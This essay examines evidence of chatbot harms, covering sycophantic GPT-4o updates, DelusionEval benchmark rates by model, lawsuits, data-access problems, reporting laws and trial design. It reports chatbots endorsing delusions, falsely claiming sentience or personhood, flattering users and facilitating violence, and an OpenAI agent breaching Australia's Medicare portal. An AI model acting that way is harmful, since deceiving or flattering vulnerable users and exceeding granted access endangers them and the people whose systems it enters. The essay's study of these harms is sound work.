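It is still hard to prove that a chatbot made a healthy person psychotic, and in early 2025 OpenAI had far less evidence than researchers have now. The company therefore had good reason not to announce a cause. But the uncertainty is a poor excuse for releasing HH, because a company can test whether a model flatters users without knowing whether flattery causes psychosis.

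A test for flattery was possible years earlier, since Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI said it was already working on its own test in April 2025, and it hurried to finish after HH. It had also tracked since early 2023 how often people used ChatGPT each hour and day, so it could have looked for users who suddenly began talking to the chatbot through the night. The Raines allege that OpenAI had the technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material but chose not to apply it to conversations about self-harm.

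OpenAI says these conversations are so rare that they are hard to measure. Users might also object to a company searching their chats for signs of mental illness. Despite these difficulties, the company published estimates seven months after the March emails. A rough count in 2024, even one wrong by half, would have given it a baseline to compare HH against.

The case for waiting to act is also weak for HH. The company could have postponed the update for a month with almost no harm to users, who would not have missed a version they had never tried. Removing GPT-4o in August was harder because some people had come to depend on it by then. The removal distressed them, and that harm is one reason to test a chatbot's personality before millions of people grow attached to it.

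### Whether the fixes held

Independent testers from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that GPT-5 recognized mental health problems more reliably than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice. It still failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over many messages.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, then tested 18 configurations of models from five companies on real conversations. Their material came from 18 of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore, Anthis and colleagues had studied, and who had mostly talked to GPT-4o. The test works as follows:

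1. The researchers cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages and selected 589 that clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. Two of the 16 are desirable: discouraging violence and discouraging self-harm.
2. They give a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and ask it to write the next reply.
3. Another model, GPT-5.1, reads the reply and grades how strongly it shows the behaviour.
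4. The researchers discard the new reply, go back to the original transcript and repeat the process at the user's next message.

The share of replies that showed four of these behaviours varied widely between models.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Facilitated violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 36.7% | 45.4% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
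| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2% | 13.9% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12.3% | 27.3% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.1% | 50.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 62.3% | 66.2% | 14.9% | 37.4% |
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 14.6% | 28.0% |

The bottom row is a misleading baseline because the researchers chose these passages for the behaviours they contained. Any model would look better than the worst moments of 18 people's conversations, and GPT-4o itself did when they reran it. The rerun GPT-4o is a fairer baseline, and comparing against it shows that OpenAI's changes had a large effect. This comparison may still understate the improvement, because the rerun used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the sycophantic updates.

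Progress was uneven, however. The older GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies, half as often as GPT-4o, so OpenAI's models got worse before they improved. Google's rate fell from 59.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 32.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest in 31.1% of replies, against 10.7% for the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.20 did worse than GPT-4o on three of the four measures in the table, more than a year after the HH affair had made the danger public. xAI had meanwhile moved towards more intimate chatbots, and in July 2025 it added animated companions that flirt with users.

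When the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of each test, the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI's claim that its models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm came from a different kind of test. OpenAI tested an earlier model, using conversations in which a user asks for instructions, and a chatbot can pass that test by withholding them. In DelusionEval, a reply counts as discouraging self-harm only if it argues against the idea. GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in the main test, so a company could truthfully report that its model doesn't facilitate self-harm even if the model often fails to discourage it.

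DelusionEval has its own weaknesses. The grading model agreed with human judges only about 78% of the time, so small differences between models are meaningless. The grader is also made by OpenAI and might favour that company's models, although an earlier check found that a Google model graded about as accurately. Because each test restores the original transcript, a model that would have calmed the user with its first reply gets no credit for it later. On the other hand, the test leaves out the memory features of real chatbots, which might strengthen a delusion from one day to the next. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

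### The lawsuits

The first important ruling came in a case against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed and treated the chatbot as a product. Companies usually prefer to call their software a service, as Futurism explains, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represent Garcia, also welcomed the judge's refusal to dismiss the case on the grounds that the chatbot's output is protected speech. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

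OpenAI faces many more cases. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports seven new suits that month alone. Three months later, a California court grouped twelve cases under one judge. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' claims, including that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). The many lawsuits over silicone implants showed that such an increase is poor evidence that the harm itself is growing.

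The question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still central to the California cases in December 2026. OpenAI argues that it is a service. The families reply that the company designed it to create emotional intimacy and that this design is the defect. The answer will affect what the families have to prove. In a product defect claim, they can concentrate on how GPT-4o behaved, while in a negligence claim they must also show that OpenAI acted carelessly, which makes the overruled staff and the usage targets more important. Either way, they have to convince a jury that the chatbot caused the harm.

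One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical conversations, romanticized death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when the boy spoke of suicide. These are one side's claims, and a single death cannot show how well the safeguards work in general. But if the logs support his account, the safeguards failed in the kind of conversation they were meant for.

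OpenAI has also failed to stop a federal case over two deaths in Connecticut. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself. Both estates have sued, and his estate's suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause that suit because of the similar one in California. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the California case would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

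State governments have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them talking. A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT made any particular person ill, the point on which Vietnam veterans lost in court.

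So far, courts have mostly forced AI companies to disclose users' conversations. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of a former boyfriend she accused of stalking her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

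In the Raine case, OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can read only the passages that each side has quoted. But in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, a California judge ordered the release of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tried to keep secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing the company. The public may learn from the logs what ChatGPT told the killer, but will also need OpenAI's internal messages to learn what its employees knew. In the GPT-4o affair, most of what is known about such messages comes from employees who spoke to reporters, several of them anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

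## Who holds the evidence on AI harms, and which harms could be missed

Investigators of the three wars often could not find out who had been exposed to the suspected cause, because armies had lost the records or never made them. But using a chatbot creates a record of exposure, so the company that runs it can usually look up when and for how long a user talked to it, which version of the model replied, and everything both sides said.

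Chat logs are an incomplete record. People delete conversations and switch between chatbots, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no log with any company. Moore and colleagues studied the chats of 19 people who had suffered delusional spirals and noted that such logs often omit part of a user's history. Even with these gaps, the logs are much better evidence than the Pentagon had on pills or pesticides.

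However, the companies' logs contain little about illness. If a heavy user stops writing for three weeks, the company cannot tell whether they were on holiday or in a psychiatric ward. Hospitals have records of who fell ill, so calculating a relative risk requires both sets of records, but outsiders can get only fragments of the companies' logs.

### What outsiders can obtain

Researchers can ask users to donate their chats. Moore and colleagues did this through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and the Human Line Project gave them more logs after removing names. The researchers excluded eight logs that were not in English, and others that were unreadable or showed no delusions. People are also unlikely to donate their chats as evidence of harm if they don't realize that something went wrong, for example because they still believe their chatbot is conscious.

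Lawsuits can reach further, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents as well as conversations. This process, called discovery, has already exposed what one social media company knew. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys that Instagram ran on random samples of its users. In a single week, 11% of those aged 13 to 15 said someone had bullied them, and 8% said they had seen content that encouraged or depicted self-harm. Facebook, which belongs to the same company, had reported that only 0.08% of views were of content that broke its rules on bullying.

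Both figures could be accurate. A teenager who looks at 150 posts a day sees 1,050 in a week. If 0.08% of posts break the rule and those posts are spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9992¹⁰⁵⁰, or about 57%. A company can therefore publish a true and reassuring figure for the percentage of posts that break a rule while a large share of its users see such posts every week.

Discovery also has limits: it requires a lawsuit, it mostly covers the people who sued, and judges often seal what it produces. The largest known transfer of chatbot logs came from a copyright dispute. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Researchers could use a sample like that to measure how common flattery is in ordinary conversations, which they cannot do with the donated logs, but the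 publishers' lawyers obtained it to look for copied articles.

Outsiders are left with the summaries that companies choose to publish. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but outsiders can't tell from this how many people do so in a year. If the same people show signs every week, the yearly figure is also 0.07%, or 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. If they are different people each week, it is 52 times as high, about 3.6%, or 29 million. Only OpenAI could narrow that range, using its own logs.

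### Why the logs stay closed

Companies have a good reason not to publish conversations, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Removing names does not solve this, since a long conversation may mention a user's town, job, illness and dead brother, and a neighbour could recognize the user from those details.

When Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval, a test of how chatbots respond to delusions, they ran the transcripts through software that replaces names and other identifiers. Eight members of the team then read the selected passages and removed what the software had missed. They did not release stretches longer than 20 messages because they judged that they could not reliably anonymize them. Delusional spirals can develop over thousands of messages, so it is hardest to share the records that are most informative about them.

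A study of whether chatbots cause illness requires data on how many hours each person used a chatbot, how late at night, and which model replied, but not the text of their conversations. With users' consent, a company could send this data to a public statistics office, which would match it to hospital records and give researchers only tables of totals. The text matters for studying how a chatbot makes someone worse. For that, Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized reports of harm through secure repositories. They would include borderline cases, in which a pattern of use looked worrying but nobody reported any harm, because these could reveal early warning signs.

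### A record for sale

An exposure record can also outlast the company that made it. Character.AI, the defendant in the first important chatbot ruling, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is seeking to sell all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports a $10 million bid from a company formed the day before, under terms that put no privacy limits on the buyer. Even if the entire bid were for the chat histories, it would amount to less than 50 cents an account.

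The data would be valuable to researchers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarizes a press release in which California's attorney general says the data includes risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. The company therefore had its own measure of which users might be in trouble. But users had reason to expect privacy. Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) quotes a Justice Department filing that says the chatbot promised users it would share nothing without their permission. The filing also calls the company's written policy "ambiguous".

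The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). By early December the court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Radar Digital's *Character.AI* (2026) reports that in October a coalition of attorneys general wanted guarantees that data would be deleted before any transfer. Deletion would protect the children who wrote the messages, but it would also destroy the best record of what the product did to them, before any jury had seen it. A court could instead keep a sealed copy and let former users decide whether researchers may use their messages.

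### Inquiries and reporting laws

Several official measures could make more of the evidence on AI harms available. They differ in how much disclosure they involve, and most would miss a harm that builds up slowly.

| Measure | Who reports to whom | What | How fast | Slow psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Seven companies, to the FTC | Safety practices, use of data, effects on children and teenagers | Once, within 45 days of receiving the order | Yes, but mainly in minors |
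| Letter from 42 state attorneys general | Chatbot developers, to the public and affected users | Sycophantic and delusional outputs | No legal deadline | Yes, but the letter is only a request |
| California companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | Operators, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Number of crisis referrals, and safety procedures | Yearly from July 2027 | Suicidal thoughts only |
| California frontier-AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the most powerful models, to the state's emergency office | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
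| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Serious incidents, including death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread | Rarely, since most chatbots are not classed as high-risk |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Possibly, if the company suspects a link |

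In September 2025, the FTC sent orders to seven AI chatbot companies with a 45-day deadline, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The companies must also explain how they use or share what they learn from conversations, according to the FTC's announcement. In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that data was arriving and that he expected to publish a report in 2027. Such studies usually take about five years. Ferguson said he had chosen only a few companies because he did not want to describe an industry that had already changed.

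Ferguson also said he wanted to understand the market before taking companies to court. This is the most defensible case for waiting, because the agency is using its powers to collect the missing evidence. But the inquiry may cover too narrow a group. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), two US senators, asked the FTC to look at older people as well. They described a man named Wongbandue, who was less able to focus after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him it was a real person and gave him a false address where they could meet.

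A separate FTC investigation may obtain documents that the study does not. Curi (2026) first reported in October, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* states that the agency is reportedly seeking records of safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Such documents usually stay confidential unless the agency brings a case.

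The attorneys general asked for much more in their December 2025 letter. They wanted developers to handle psychological harm the way they handle security breaches, to publish timetables for detecting and responding to it, and to warn users who had received dangerous replies. They also wanted outside auditors to be free to test models before release and publish the results without the developer's approval. The letter is not binding, but the officials who signed it can sue.

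California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include ChatGPT. Operators must publish how they respond to suicidal users and, from July 2027, report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. A rise in that number could mean that more users are suicidal, that the software has become better at detecting them, or that the company has grown. Adam Raine's conversations would have added more than 100 referrals, but the report would not show how those conversations ended. The law does not require operators to count delusions.

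SB 53, which took effect the same day, focuses on disasters. Critical safety incidents under the law include cases where developers lose control of a model and someone dies or is injured, and cases where a "catastrophic risk" occurs. The law defines that risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate homes, they would not count as a single incident.

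The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider, since it includes serious harm to one person's health. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for some systems. A separate duty to report serious incidents has applied to the most powerful general models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. A voluntary code on how to comply with this duty mentions mental as well as physical harm, and gives companies 15 days to report it, or 10 days if someone has died.

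Under the code, the time limit starts when the company knows of or reasonably suspects a causal link. For an explosion, that would be the same day, but a company can honestly remain unsure for years about what caused a psychosis that developed over three months in a man who had also lost his job. A company that is denying the link in court also has a strong reason to remain unsure.

American states are passing chatbot laws without waiting for better evidence. Sixteen did so in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The report found that commercial chatbots still had no independent, verifiable system for reporting incidents. It also concluded from the history of social media that voluntary promises had largely failed and that a lack of public data had delayed action. It recommended that Virginia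 pass new legislation, partly to produce such data.

### How medicines are monitored

Drug regulators collect reports of possible harm without requiring the manufacturer to decide whether its drug was the cause. In the United States, a drug company must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days about any serious and unexpected illness in someone who took its product, whether or not the company thinks the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients may send reports too. The agency then looks for patterns that no single doctor could see.

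Such reports cannot give the rate of an illness, but regulators partly overcome this by comparing products. Suppose 60 of 400 reports about one chatbot mention mania (15%), compared with 100 of 2,000 reports about all the others (5%). That threefold difference is a reason to investigate the chatbot, even if nobody knows how many people use it. A newspaper story linking the chatbot to mania could produce the same ratio, so the comparison alone does not show that the chatbot causes mania.

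This kind of monitoring works best for rare, distinctive illnesses. Regulators' reports helped identify the lymphoma linked to breast implants, which careful studies had been too small to find. Such reports would be much less useful for detecting loneliness caused by chatbots, because many people are lonely anyway and few would think to report a chatbot for it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI. Governor Newsom requested the report when he vetoed the state's earlier AI bill. Developers would have to report harms, and users could choose to. The agency in charge would share reports with whichever regulator had authority over the problem, so a new law might not be needed for each kind of harm. A developer that had tested its product thoroughly and published a summary might be excused from some reporting.

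Bommasani and colleagues note that even where reporting is compulsory, as with some reactions to vaccines, many people do not comply. They add that somebody has to read the reports, and cite an estimate that a US system for reporting cyberattacks will cost billions of dollars over ten years. They suggest shielding companies from some penalties when they report. They also say that reporting should complement randomized trials and large studies rather than replace them.

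They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because too many vague reports would hide the useful ones. That is sensible, but it matters a great deal which harms come first. SB 53 started with catastrophes. An equally narrow definition could start with harm to individuals, covering any user who the company learns has died by suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital within, say, 30 days of heavy use. Many of these cases would be coincidences. A regulator would expect that and look for differences between models, as drug regulators do between drugs.

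### A breach in Australia

A sudden event is much easier to recognize. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

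This case raised no scientific question. A break-in happens on a specific date and requires an intruder, and the portal's operator can keep access logs that do not depend on OpenAI. The delay of about three months was in telling the victim. A law requiring notification within days could have prevented that delay, though SB 53 would probably not have applied even in California, since nobody seems to have been hurt.

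Reporting deadlines help much less when a harm is gradual, because there is no obvious day to start counting from. A government that judged its reporting laws by how quickly it heard about break-ins could conclude that the laws worked well, even if it heard nothing about gradual harms, which are the ones it most needs the laws for.

### Which harms are likely to be recognized late

The military histories suggest five warning signs: a long delay between exposure and harm, symptoms that are common anyway, no exposure record outside the institution, sufferers who are easy to doubt, and serious consequences for the institution if it admits the harm. The table applies these signs to four harms from AI. Its last row is a rough judgement based on a few histories.

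| | Chatbot-linked crises | Emotional dependence | Loss of learning | Agent breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Days to months | Months to years | One term for grades, perhaps years for skills | None |
| Common without AI? | Psychosis is rare, but suicidal thoughts are not | Yes, loneliness is common | Yes, many students do badly | No |
| Exposure record outside the company? | Only donated or disclosed chats | Almost none | Partly, where a school provides the tool | Usually, the victim's own logs |
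| Are sufferers easily doubted? | Yes, many have been ill before | Yes, they chose the chatbot and like it | Yes, they may seem lazy | No |
| Cost of admission | High, because of lawsuits | Very high, because frequent use is the business | Moderate | Moderate |
| Likely delay | Months for a first response, years for agreement on cause | A decade or more | A few years, less with trials | Weeks to months |

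Chatbot-linked crises have already been partly recognized. Deaths and hospital admissions are definite events, and families have sued over them. The dispute about cause is slower and remains unresolved, and the company holds most of the evidence on exposure to the chatbot.

Parents and legislators worry about emotional dependence on chatbots, but it still has all five warning signs of a harm that could be missed. JCOTS cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Many of them probably benefit. If some slowly stop seeing their friends, each will have another plausible explanation, such as a move, a breakup or a bad year, and few will complain about a product they enjoy. Doctors have no test for emotional dependence on chatbots, and a company that wanted to reduce it might have to persuade its most loyal customers to leave.

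Students who learn less may not notice either, because the work they hand in looks better. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial with 30 instructors at an American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. But in Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), eight weeks with a teacher-supervised AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. The effect seems to depend on how a school uses the tool, so neither result can be applied to AI tutors in general.

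### What randomized trials can settle

Those trials took weeks or months to answer a question that could have taken years to answer by observation alone. They assigned tutors at random, so the results are unlikely to reflect only a difference in whether weaker or stronger students wanted one.

Trials work well for learning because every student gets a grade. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, by the usual standard of significance, researchers need roughly

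15.7/*d*²

people in each group. For a difference of 0.37 that is about 115 students, or rather more if whole classes are assigned together.

A rare illness is much harder to study this way. If the yearly risk is *p*₁ in one group and *p*₂ in the other, each group needs roughly

7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. About 26.6 in 100,000 adults develop a psychotic disorder each year. To find out whether a chatbot doubles that risk, researchers would have to follow nearly 90,000 people in each group for a year. To detect an increase of 5%, they would need about 24 million.

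Only a company has that many users to assign, but it could not ethically give some of them a version it believed to be dangerous. It could instead randomly assign a safeguard, such as a 2 a.m. reminder to stop or a model that flatters less. It could also measure effects that appear sooner and more often than psychosis, including lost sleep, less time with friends, and greater certainty about an implausible belief. OpenAI was already comparing versions of GPT-4o on groups of users in the spring of 2025, so adding a few questions about sleep would have cost little. Improvement on these measures would be encouraging, but it would not prove that fewer people became ill.

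Trials are weakest for emotional dependence. A month-long 2024 study by OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how much to talk, so the study could not show whether heavy use made people unhappy. In a longer trial, researchers would have trouble keeping the comparison group away from chatbots. Suppose years of heavy use raise the share of people who withdraw from their friends from 10% to 20%. If 60% of the comparison group take up another chatbot anyway, 16% of that group will withdraw, and the difference will shrink from ten points to four. The researchers would need more than seven times as many people to detect it. By the time they finished, the company would probably have retired the model they were testing.

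Outside researchers can rarely run these trials on a company's product. Lubin and colleagues describe the same obstacle in social media, where platforms constantly experiment on their users but seldom let independent scientists do so. They propose that courts require access to data and experiments as part of a judgment or settlement, along with regular measurements of whether users are better off. Judges have imposed comparable conditions on makers of other harmful products. The families suing OpenAI in California could ask for such access, but they would first have to win or reach a settlement.
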